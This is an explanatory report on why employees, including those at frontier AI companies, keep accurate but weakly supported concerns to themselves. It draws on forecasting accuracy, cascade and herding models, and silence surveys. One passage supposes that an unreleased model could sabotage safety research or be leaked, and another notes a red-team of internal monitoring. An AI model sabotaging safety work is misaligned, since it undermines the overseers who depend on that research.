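# Why accurate early warnings about AI organizations go unvoiced, and how to elicit them

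## What an early warning is and where it can be lost

An early warning is a concern about an organization that someone with inside knowledge holds before the harm is public. People often sense trouble in their workplace long before a crisis and say nothing to anyone who could act. Researchers have studied this silence in fields such as aviation, medicine and intelligence work. It is now a practical problem for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Much of what matters at these companies happens out of public view.

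An engineer at such a company has worked under the same executive for a year. In March the executive told a customer that a security review was complete when it had a week left. In June the executive separately promised two teams first use of the same computers. In September the executive said in a meeting that the legal department had approved a contract, but a lawyer later mentioned that nobody had asked the department. The review did finish, the teams reached an agreement, and the contract was fine. The engineer cannot prove that any of this was important, and haste or a mix-up could explain each episode. But the engineer no longer quite believes the executive about anything, including whether the next model is safe to release.

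That is a hard-to-justify concern, one that its holder takes seriously but cannot prove. Another example is a bare estimate, such as a 10% chance that a project ends in disaster. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, described a real case of the pattern on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that after years of incidents the four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and unlike the engineer, the directors had the power to act on a pattern.

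The engineer exercises voice by telling someone with the power to act. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern, so a colleague who noticed nothing is not silent in this sense. Whistleblowing is narrower than voice. It means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization who can act on it, and three small untruths may not count as wrongdoing or danger. The engineer may fear retaliation, which is punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, lost projects or a damaged reputation. Leaving does not always free a person to talk, because some departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, which contractually forbids criticizing the company.

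### Four points of loss

The engineer may never form a concern, because three incidents spread over seven months are easy to treat separately. The sociologist Barry Turner built a model of disasters around this stage. In the model, as the article *Barry Turner* describes it, people start with shared beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. An "incubation period" follows, in which events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Legal protection doesn't help at this stage, because there is nothing yet to report. An occasion to compare the incidents helps, as does an analysis that makes a vague worry specific. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes one such analysis. The head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts had said they were concerned about the tiles that shielded the space shuttle from heat on reentry.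 Paté-Cornell and a graduate student turned that concern into a risk analysis, using data from the first 33 flights and four parameters for each tile, including the heat it had to bear.

The engineer may also form the concern but keep it private because voicing it seems too risky personally. Everyone has a threshold for speaking, which is how likely they must think they are to be right before the risk seems worth taking. Weak evidence often leaves them below it. The remedy is to make speaking less risky or more likely to achieve something. Training people to be more observant would give more of them concerns without making them more willing to speak.

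Suppose instead that the engineer tells a manager, the lawyer mentions the contract to the head of legal, and someone on one of the two teams complains to a friend about the computers. Each listener hears one oddity and reasonably dismisses it. The missing step is pooling, which means combining separate people's partial evidence into one judgment. Pooling needs a person or a device that receives all the pieces. Promises of secrecy can hinder it, because a listener who has promised to tell nobody cannot compare what they heard with what others heard.

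Finally, the right person may hear the whole story and do nothing. The review *Organizational disasters*, which covers cases including the collapse of Barings Bank and the breakup of the shuttle Columbia, found that difficulties with information can keep organizations from acting on warning signals as well as from noticing them. More reports will not fix this and may make the important ones harder to pick out. The listener needs to have a duty to respond, or the speaker needs someone else to tell.

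From outside, all four failures look the same, because nobody seems to have said anything before something went wrong. The failures also compound. If half of all concerns get past each point, one in sixteen leads to action, and completely fixing one point raises that only to one in eight. So a company whose main problem is an indifferent board should expect little from a hotline.

Organizations have tried four main mechanisms for bringing concerns out:

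- Anonymous and confidential reporting channels lower the risk of speaking: in an anonymous channel nobody knows who reported, and in a confidential one the recipient knows and promises not to tell.
- An internal prediction market pools what employees know by letting them trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so that the price works as a probability estimate.
- In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why, which gives half-formed doubts a reason to take shape.
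- A designated dissenter, or devil's advocate, has the assigned job of arguing against the prevailing view, unlike an authentic dissenter, who argues against it out of belief that it is wrong.

None of the four obliges anyone to act on what comes out.

### What "accurate" means for a 10% warning

If the engineer puts the chance of serious harm within a year at 10% and none occurs, the estimate may still have been right, since a year without serious harm was the most likely result. If a colleague had put the chance at 1%, that year would favor the colleague's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 (99% to 90%), whereas serious harm would have favored the engineer's by ten to one. It therefore takes many uneventful years to show that such warnings are too high. Even if 10% is accurate every time, the chance that no harm follows any of a series of independent warnings stays above 5% until there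 are 29 of them.

Accuracy therefore has to be a property of many warnings, and it has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, which tested a crowd's forecasts, gives the example that about 20% of the forecasts made at a probability of 0.20 should correspond to outcomes that occurred. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who gives every project the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which projects are more likely to fail.

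The Brier score combines the two. For N forecasts, where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared error:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. If someone gives a hundred warnings at 10% and ten come true, they score 0.09. A colleague who said 0% every time would score 0.10, and an alarmist who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The careful warner beats the dismissive colleague by only 0.01, and the colleague was right 90 times out of 100. The Brier score doesn't account for the severity of the harm, which is usually the reason a 10% warning is worth hearing.

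Mandel and Barnes (2014) give an example of such a record in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They took 1,514 forecasts that an intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability, and had experts determine what had happened. The mean Brier score was 0.074, and the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes. The analysts were too cautious, which nobody could have known from any single forecast. The correction that best fitted the whole record would turn a forecast of 10% into about 1%.

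These were professionals whose job was to forecast and who risked little by doing so, so their results aren't direct evidence about employees with misgivings about a boss. The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes had to exclude are more like workplace concerns. About 16% of the forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and about 20% of the numerical ones described the event too loosely for anyone to tell whether it had occurred. Most workplace concerns would have both problems. Nobody can score "Something is off about this executive" until someone restates it as an event with a date, for instance that an outside audit will find a false statement in a safety report by next December. Mandel and Barnes note that even intelligence agencies seldom track the accuracy of their forecasts this way.

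### Missing false alarms

Without a scorecard, most knowledge of early warnings comes from disasters, which are a biased sample. Suppose a hundred companies each have one employee who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and ten of the companies fail. Investigators and journalists will find an insider at each of those ten who had feared it. Nobody investigates the other ninety, and their worried employees have no reason to publicize a fear that didn't come true. The public record then contains ten warnings, all correct, when the true rate was one in ten. Case reports can establish that a warning existed and what became of it, but only a record begun before the outcome was known can establish how often such warnings are right.

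Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it, makes this worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of past events, telling some of them the outcome, and asking how likely that outcome had been. Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his work owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which traced how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been lost in noise before the attack.

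The strength of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. In a 2022 experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome about 61% likely in hindsight and 50% likely when told to answer as if they didn't yet know it. Those who answered in hindsight first lowered their ratings by almost ten percentage points when the researchers then asked for a foresight answer, so a careful interviewer may be able to undo some of the bias.

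An error of about ten points is much smaller than the error selection can produce. In the example of the hundred companies, selection makes one in ten look like ten in ten. Selection would distort the record even if every witness had a perfect memory. Both problems are reasons to trust a dated note or a logged forecast over a recollection.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders at AI companies

Frontier AI companies use their strongest models internally before the public can test them, and they may never release some of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use from late February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Harm can start during that period, because an unreleased model, or an employee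 with access to it, could sabotage safety research or leak the model.

The law so far relies mainly on what companies write about themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use. According to Delaney and colleagues, the two state laws hold a company to the safety plan it publishes but set no minimum standard for the plan. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose. Few outsiders get the access needed for closer inspection, but it can be productive. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found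 several new vulnerabilities.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that the public knows about these companies' practices mostly from what the companies chose or had to disclose. It cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Employees are the main other source, and the law protects them unevenly. The report points out that many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, while some plainly risky acts are legal. SB 53 has since narrowed that gap by requiring companies to follow their published plans, but the engineer's three small untruths would probably still not be covered.

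FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Although it trained no AI models, it is relevant here because it funded AI safety work and because people who had doubts about its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, have since written down what they knew and when. At least one of these accounts includes a probability logged a year before the collapse.

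## Why a reasonable person with weak evidence stays silent

The engineer who no longer believes the executive has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose that voicing the concern costs the engineer 10 if it proves unfounded, in goodwill, assignments and a name for sound judgment, and brings 30 if it proves right. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters. If p is the chance of being right, speaking is worth

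30p − 10(1 − p)

to the engineer. That is above zero only when p is above 25%, which is the engineer's threshold for speaking. For a loss of L and a gain of G, the threshold is L/(L + G).

The company, by contrast, benefits from hearing any concern with more than a 1% chance of being right, because it can investigate for 1 and, if the trouble is real, avert a loss of 100. At 10%, the engineer would lose 6 on average by speaking and the company would gain 9. The engineer therefore keeps quiet, as does everyone else whose concern falls between 1% and 25%. Each of them thinks the concern is probably wrong, and none of them is irrational or even especially timid.

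A little encouragement won't close this gap. Halving the loss to 5 lowers the threshold to 14%, which still leaves a 10% concern unvoiced. To reach 1%, the company would have to cut the loss to about 0.3 or raise the gain to 990. Cutting the loss to zero would go too far, because the engineer would then gain from raising even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, which isn't worth the company's 1. The example also optimistically assumes that people who turn out to be right come out ahead. If they lose too, the engineer is better off staying silent however likely the problem is.

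### What five people know together

Suppose this kind of trouble exists in 5% of comparable cases, and five employees each hold one independent clue that is twice as likely to appear when there is trouble as when there isn't. The odds of trouble start at 1 to 19, and each clue doubles them. One clue raises them to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. All five raise them to 32 to 19, or about 63%.

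Each of the five is far below 25% and says nothing. Any three of them would reach 30% if they pooled their evidence, and would then have reason to speak. But none knows that the others have any evidence, and asking around carries some of the same risk as reporting.

The gain depends on the clues being independent. If all five employees heard the same rumour from the same lawyer, the company has one clue and the probability is still 9.5%. Counting each employee as a separate clue would wrongly give 63%. If the five stories trace back to two separate sources, the probability is 17%.

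Whoever pools the evidence also needs to hear from people who noticed nothing. Suppose an employee in a position to notice has a 40% chance of picking up a clue if there is trouble and a 20% chance if there isn't. Seeing nothing then lowers the odds of trouble, multiplying them by 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). If five of ten such employees have a clue and five don't, the pooled estimate is 29%. Only the five with clues would call a hotline, so anyone who adds up the calls without asking how many people could have called will overestimate the chance of trouble.

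If an investigation costs only 1, the company should investigate without any clues, because 5% is already above 1%. Pooling matters more when an investigation costs more. At a cost of 20, no single clue would justify investigating, but the five together would. Experiments on unshared information test how well groups combine clues once they are talking, while the models below concern why people may never share their clues at all.

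### Following the people who went first

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. For example, reviewers might each approve a product release or object to it. The release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer has a private hint that is right with probability p, which is above one half. Reviewers see earlier reviewers' decisions but not their hints.

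The first reviewer follows their own hint, so the second can infer that hint from the decision. If the second reviewer's hint agrees, they make the same decision. If it conflicts, the two hints cancel and they flip a coin. Suppose both approve. The third reviewer then knows that the first hint was good and that the second probably was, so they approve even if their own hint is bad. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from that approval, so they are in the same position and also approve, as does everyone after them. This is an informational cascade, in which twenty approvals can contain the evidence of fewer than two people.

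Cascades start easily and are often wrong. Even if the hints are almost worthless, the chance that ten people will start a cascade is above 99.9%. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives an example in which hints are right 55% of the time and the group settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of one person deciding alone.

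Agreement breaks more easily in a cascade than in groups where people conform because they fear punishment or like to fit in. In those groups, each new conformist makes the agreement firmer. Later decisions in a cascade add no evidence, so public news weaker than one person's hint can end the cascade. In a simulation by Bikhchandani and colleagues with hints that were right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade was 81% with no public news, 86% with an average of one release per thousand people and 98% with ten. Letting people see each other's hints also helps, because a long enough run of hints against the group's choice will then reverse it. A manager will therefore learn more by asking reviewers for their reasons than by asking for a show of hands.

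The third reviewer could still object. Bikhchandani and Sharma show that if people care about everyone's results as much as their own, the third person acts on an unfavorable hint, because that is the only way to pass it on. This holds if at least two people have yet to decide and the hints are not nearly perfect. A cascade still forms eventually, but much later and on far more evidence. So following the crowd is reasonable for the individual partly because the harm falls on other people.

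Prices can also prevent cascades, without requiring anyone to be altruistic. In the stock market version that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, every purchase raises the price until someone with only public information would be indifferent between buying and selling. Each trader then acts on their own private hint, so no cascade starts. This is why prediction markets are appealing in theory, although herding can return if traders don't know how well informed the others are.

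In the worked example, a cascade of silence begins with the first employee. An employee with a clue has an estimate of 9.5% and stays silent, as does an employee without one, so silence carries no information. If the engineer mistakenly takes the silence of four colleagues to mean that all four saw nothing, the engineer's estimate falls from 9.5% to about 3%, lower than it was before anyone noticed anything.

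### Being wrong alone

In a cascade, people go along with others because they sincerely think the others are probably right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives a less innocent reason: managers may ignore what they know and copy others to protect their reputations.

In their model, each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Able managers receive real information and the others receive noise. Two managers consider the same investment in turn, and their employers later judge them by what they chose and how it went. Able managers tend to see the same thing, so agreement suggests that both are able. Even if the investment fails, the employers can blame bad luck that misled two able people. A manager who disagreed and was wrong has no such excuse, so the second manager copies the first.

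Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this happens more widely than Scharfstein and Stein thought. The effect is stronger when able people share the same errors, but outside a special case it occurs even when they don't. The comment also shows how sure of their own ability people have to be before they disagree. Suppose able managers always see the same thing, half of all managers are able, and the second manager has private grounds for putting their own chance of being able at 60%. Disagreeing with the first manager proves that they can't both be able, so even observers who accept the 60% would lower it to 43%, which is below the 50% the manager would keep by conforming. Only someone more than two-thirds sure of their own ability gains by disagreeing.

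A culture that admires dissent can get noise as well as information. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when people partly know their own ability, some of the less able contradict their predecessors merely to look confident.

Only the reputational model implies that people may go along with a decision they privately expect to fail, and that they will stop doing so once nobody can trace the judgment to them. Anonymity would not lead a reviewer in a cascade to object, because the earlier approvals have actually persuaded them. Concerns that are hard to justify are especially likely to go unvoiced for reputational reasons. Someone who warns of 10% risks, and is perfectly calibrated, will look wrong nine times out of ten to a manager who judges each warning by what happened next.

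### Waiting for company

People may also agree in private that something is wrong and deny it in public. The economist Timur Kuran called publicly stating a preference one doesn't hold "preference falsification." He used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise even revolutionaries.

In Kuran's model, each person choosing which side to support in public weighs the reward or punishment for supporting it and the discomfort of professing a view they don't hold. Supporting a side brings more reward or less punishment as more people join it. People ignore the effect of their choice on the political outcome, because one voice among millions barely changes it. When the visible opposition grows, people join it one after another, starting with those who most dislike the government. Until then the government looks secure, partly because people who oppose it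 still support it in public.

In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. In December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's own lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Afterwards the revolution seemed inevitable, because it had exposed the discontent people had been hiding. Kuran deliberately picked revolutions that nobody had foreseen, so they illustrate his model but don't test it. A company also differs from a country, because one person speaking up in a team of five can change the result.

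How far such a movement goes can depend on a single person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This report calls it a "joining point" to distinguish it from the threshold for speaking. In a crowd of a hundred people with joining points of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person at 1 is replaced by another person at 2, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins because everyone else needs at least two others to act first.

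The worked example behaves the same way if the people who speak share the loss of 10 equally. The first speaker needs a concern of at least 25%, the second 14.3%, the third 10%, the fourth 7.7% and the fifth 6.25%. Five employees with concerns of 26%, 15%, 11%, 8% and 7% will therefore all speak, even if they learn nothing from one another. If the 15% were 13%, only the first would speak. Management would then hear from one employee instead of five, although the staff's concerns would be almost the same. The five employees who each hold a 9.5% concern all stay silent, because each would speak only after three others had.

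Kuran and Granovetter's distinctive prediction is that protest can start abruptly. If they are right, a secret ballot would reveal far more discontent than people express openly, and the size of a protest would be a poor guide to how many people share the concern. Granovetter concludes more generally that inferring what individuals want from what a group did is hazardous. The same caution applies whether a group produces one complaint or none.

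### Leaving it to someone else

Silence can persist even when everyone knows about the trouble and is sure that the others know too. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyzed a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but only those who volunteer have to give something up. The worked example has so far given employees no stake in the company's fate. Suppose now that a report by anyone is worth 12 to every employee who shares the concern, and that each person who reports gives up 6.

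A sole witness would speak. With several witnesses, each would prefer that someone else did, and neither speaking nor waiting is best regardless of what the others do. If they all reason alike and can't coordinate, each speaks with just the probability that leaves the others indifferent between speaking and waiting. Speaking is worth 12 − 6 = 6. Waiting is worth 12 unless all the others wait too. With n witnesses who each stay silent with probability q, the two are equal when

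12(1 − q^(n − 1)) = 6

With two witnesses, each speaks half the time, so nobody speaks 25% of the time. With five, each speaks only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 42%, approaching 50% as the group grows. Being able to leave it to someone else doesn't benefit any of the witnesses, since each still gets 6 on average, the same as from speaking.

Only this model implies that extra witnesses make silence more likely, whereas every extra witness helped in the pooling example. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of various sizes. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but the chance that nobody volunteered did not follow the theory. So there is better evidence that individuals are more reluctant to speak in larger groups than that larger groups are more likely to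 stay silent. A company can avoid the problem by making one named person responsible for reporting, since that person is then in the same position as a sole witness.

### What a high threshold keeps out

So far silence has appeared only as a loss, but it also filters out noise, and the company in the example needed no filter because it could investigate cheaply without hurting anyone. Suppose instead that an investigation takes up 10 in senior people's time and, if the concern is unfounded, does 20 in damage to the innocent person under suspicion. Hearing a concern is then worth

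100p − 10 − 20(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is above 25%. The engineer's threshold, which looked far too high, is now exactly right.

The difference is large when weak concerns are numerous. Suppose there are 1,000 concerns, each with a 2% chance of being right, and 20 are. With the original figures, investigating them all imposes a burden of 1,000 and averts harm of 2,000. With the new figures, the burden is 10,000 in time plus 19,600 in harm to 980 innocent people, and the harm averted is still only 2,000.

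Even if each investigation takes little effort, there may not be time for all of them. Say that investigators can look into 50 concerns a year, and they receive the thousand weak ones plus 20 stronger ones that each have a 30% chance of being right. If they can't tell which are which and choose at random, they will find one or two real problems. If a 25% threshold had kept the weak concerns away, they would have looked into all 20 strong ones and found about six. Investigators who could tell strong concerns from weak ones would do slightly better without the threshold, because they could look into all 20 strong concerns and still have room for 30 weak ones. The case for a high threshold is therefore strongest where listeners can't tell the two apart, and weaker where employees can say how sure they are and why.

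Malice is harder to deal with. In the original example, someone who would gain 5 from seeing a rival investigated has a threshold of 12.5%. Without a penalty for false alarms, that person would report the rival with no evidence. The penalty protects the rival. It also makes a report more believable, because the listener knows the speaker had something to lose.

A shaky warning can also do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that releasing noisy information before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off. Early deciders rely on the announcement instead of their own evidence, so later ones learn less from watching them. The paper's example is the early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol, which set off a fad that ended when a study contradicted them. Once a cascade has begun, however, more public information benefits everyone, because people were no longer learning anything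 from each other's decisions. The argument for silence applies less to telling one investigator in private than to broadcasting a weak concern to everyone.

These are good reasons to have a filter, but fear is a poor one because it screens people by how much they have to lose as well as by how much they know. In the worked example, an employee with savings and other job offers might lose only 2 from a false alarm and would speak up if 6% sure. A colleague whose visa depends on the job might lose 60 and would need to be 67% sure. The company therefore hears about the first employee's faint suspicion but not about a disaster the second thinks is probable. Escrow, which holds a report back until others match it, and deliberately noisy reporting, which gives each reporter deniability, are meant to reduce the personal risk while keeping some of the filtering.

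### What the models leave open

Concerns go unvoiced whenever a person's threshold for raising them is higher than the organization's, which is likely where one person bears the risk of speaking and many share the benefit. This is true whatever numbers the models use, but how many concerns go unvoiced depends on those numbers, which are invented here. The models show that reasonable people can produce a disastrous silence, but not how often they do.

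An outsider can't tell which model applies just by watching, because a silent meeting fits all four. It also fits a simpler explanation, that everyone saw the same evidence and separately judged it too weak to mention. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" when investors do it, and say it may be impossible in practice to distinguish from real imitation. Working out why people imitated each other is even harder without data on what they privately expected.

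A remedy for one cause of silence can aggravate another. Anonymity helps employees who are protecting their reputations, but if everyone is waiting for someone else to report, it may also hide the fact that nobody has. To find out which cause it faces, a company would need to ask its employees what they believed, what they feared and whom they expected to speak.

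## What employees say about why they keep quiet

For decades, organizational psychologists have asked employees why they keep quiet, mostly outside the AI industry, where surveys of staff are still few. The answers suggest that people usually keep quiet to protect themselves, and seldom because others have persuaded them that nothing is wrong. Many also feel that it is improper to raise a problem without proof or a solution, a cause of silence that the models omit.

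### Silence as a shared habit

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) model why employees across a company withhold information about problems. In their model, this silence begins with managers, some of whom believe that employees speak up mainly to serve their own interests and have nothing new or useful to say. The model predicts more silence where a few people at the top make the decisions and where managers differ demographically from their staff.

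Employees watch one another, swap stories and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. This belief can spread from one sensitive subject to all of them. A new engineer could learn from colleagues never to question an executive, even without seeing anyone punished for it. People who hold the belief never test it, so they can keep overestimating the risk long after an intolerant manager has left.

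The 2000 paper presents a theory and no data of its own. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, by the same two authors, cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought that their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Most employees would take a concern to a first-level supervisor.

### Forty interviews

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their superiors. The researchers recruited them from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university by offering a raffle for a restaurant gift certificate. The interviewees had spent an average of four years in their current jobs, and 30% worked in financial services.

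Of the 40 employees, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. 51% were generally comfortable speaking to their superiors about problems, 26% were comfortable only with some people or on some issues, and 23% were not comfortable at all.

The 85% figure is widely quoted, sometimes inaccurately. *Financial News*, in a passage reprinted in NYU Stern's *Vice Dean Morrison & Prof. Milliken's research on organizational silence is featured* (2013), described the MBA students as executives. The figure is also easy to overread, since it could be this high even if people rarely kept quiet. Someone who has one concern a month for four years, and has a 4% chance of withholding each, has an 86% chance of withholding at least one. The 23% who were not comfortable at all are better evidence of a serious problem, although that is about nine people.

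Most of what they withheld was fairly ordinary, so a hotline for misconduct would miss it. Fifteen people (37.5%) mentioned the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, and 14 (35%) mentioned problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it. The next most common concerns were pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), the person's own career (20%), ethics or fairness (20%), harassment or abuse (17.5%) and conflict with a coworker (15%). One consultant thought a senior colleague was incompetent but did not want to hurt his feelings or seem to be complaining. A man at a non-profit said staff generally kept quiet about holes in the research process.

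The interviewees gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and most gave more than one:

| Reason | People (of 40) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 13 | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 12 | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 10 | 25% |
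| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 | 20% |
| Unsupportive or distant supervisor | 8 | 20% |

Among the fears and beliefs employees mentioned, fear of a negative label was the most common, followed by fear of damaging a relationship, the belief that speaking up is futile, and fear of retaliation. The sample is so small that three more mentions of retaliation would have tied it with labels. It is safer to conclude that people worry about their standing with colleagues about as often as about punishment than to rely on this order.

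Employees mentioned inexperience, short tenure or low rank more often than any single fear. The researchers treat this as a circumstance that makes the fears worse, because junior people have less power and credibility. Three later studies by Morrison, See and Pan, one of them a laboratory experiment, support this view. According to NYU Stern, they found that feeling powerless was a key factor in silence, but much less so for employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. Income seems to matter less. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of a 2010 article by Detert, Burris and Harrison, reports no difference in withholding by income, education or gender among 439 full-time employees. People with savings or secure visas might still speak more freely, but this finding can't settle that, because high earners may also have more to lose.

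Employees feared being labeled troublemakers because of what they expected to follow. Milliken and colleagues pieced the following sequence together from the interviews and call it speculative. Coworkers trust the "troublemaker" less and leave that person out of discussions. Without their cooperation, the person does the job less well, which leads to fewer promotions and even less credibility. One interviewee worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family." If the harm happens this way, a rule against retaliation offers limited protection, because nobody has to fire, demote or threaten anyone.

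The interviews also help to choose between the models of silence. Of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise something, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. That is hard to reconcile with an informational cascade, in which other people's approval persuades each newcomer that nothing is wrong. It fits Kuran's account of people who privately share a concern but publicly conform. The interviews don't directly support the volunteer's dilemma, since leaving the matter to someone else is not among the main reasons people gave, though few people would want to admit it.

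The list also doesn't include people who kept quiet because they weren't sure they were right. The interviewers asked about issues that people felt they could not raise, so a worry that someone had thought 10% likely to be right and then dropped would probably not have come to mind. The best-known interviews on silence may therefore have largely missed concerns that were hard to justify.

No one checked whether the concerns were correct, either. The senior colleague may have been competent, and the interviewees were describing events from memory and from their own point of view. Their answers are evidence that people often feel unable to speak, but we can't tell from them how much accurate information the companies lost.

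### Waiting for proof

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied why employees hold back even suggestions meant to help their company. From interviews at a large corporation, they concluded that employees hold "implicit voice theories," unexamined assumptions about when speaking up to a superior is dangerous or inappropriate. They then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed more widely. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence even after accounting for other known influences.

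The five beliefs, for which Agility Visual gives sample wording, are roughly these:

- People who helped to create a process will take offense if someone suggests changing it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem with the boss in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of the group by speaking up without warning.
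- Speaking up damages a person's career.

An engineer who held all five beliefs could raise a concern only by going to the boss in private with proof and a solution. Here the boss is the executive whom the engineer no longer believes, so even that would be of little use.

Demanding data or a solution especially discourages employees from reporting weak evidence. Agility Visual's example is "Unless you have clear solutions, you shouldn't speak up about problems." Whether employees can solve a problem has little to do with whether they are right that it exists. The engineer can't solve the problem of an untruthful executive, because only the board can order a dismissal. The demand for data also ignores the stakes, since a 10% chance of catastrophe fails to meet it just as a 10% chance of a late delivery does. In the earlier example, five employees who pooled their clues reached 63%, which was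 ample reason to speak but not proof.

This belief can also silence people who have nothing to fear. If a false alarm did the engineer no harm, the threshold for speaking would fall to zero, but an engineer who thinks it wrong to accuse someone on a hunch would still say nothing. Similarly, Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, say that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. Employees also told the two researchers that they felt hurt and frustrated by their own silence, according to Adam Smith, Esq., a site about the business of law firms, so indifference is a poor explanation.

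An anonymous hotline protects employees from retaliation, so it may do little for those who stay quiet because they think it is improper to raise a concern without proof. A form for reporting unproven concerns, with a space for how likely each one is, would address that belief directly, although none of these studies tried one.

The belief that one needs proof before speaking up is partly sensible, since investigations take time and can hurt innocent people. Edmondson (2021), in *Reflections*, calls productive silence "processing" and unproductive silence "withholding." An engineer who stays quiet for a week to ask the lawyer about the contract is processing. If she then keeps waiting for proof that will never come, she is withholding, and she may not notice the change.

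The belief that one needs proof before speaking up may differ from the other beliefs. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal (*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*). Among members of the same team, three beliefs tended to go together: that speaking up hurts careers, that it offends whoever created a process, and that one shouldn't go over the boss's head. The demand for proof and the rule against public embarrassment did not fit well with these three. Perhaps careful people wait for proof whether or not they are afraid. But the researchers used only two questions for each belief, so the poor fit could be due to the questionnaire.

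Researchers disagree about whether a company can change these beliefs. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that prompting people to feel anger or fear did not change the beliefs, and that in four organizations teammates' beliefs were no more alike than other people's. Glassenberg concluded that the workplace has little effect. In the larger Portuguese sample, about 23% of the variation was between teams, though some of that could come from like-minded people joining or staying in the same team. A new manager might therefore change such beliefs somewhat, but a campaign urging employees to speak up probably won't erase what they learned early in life.

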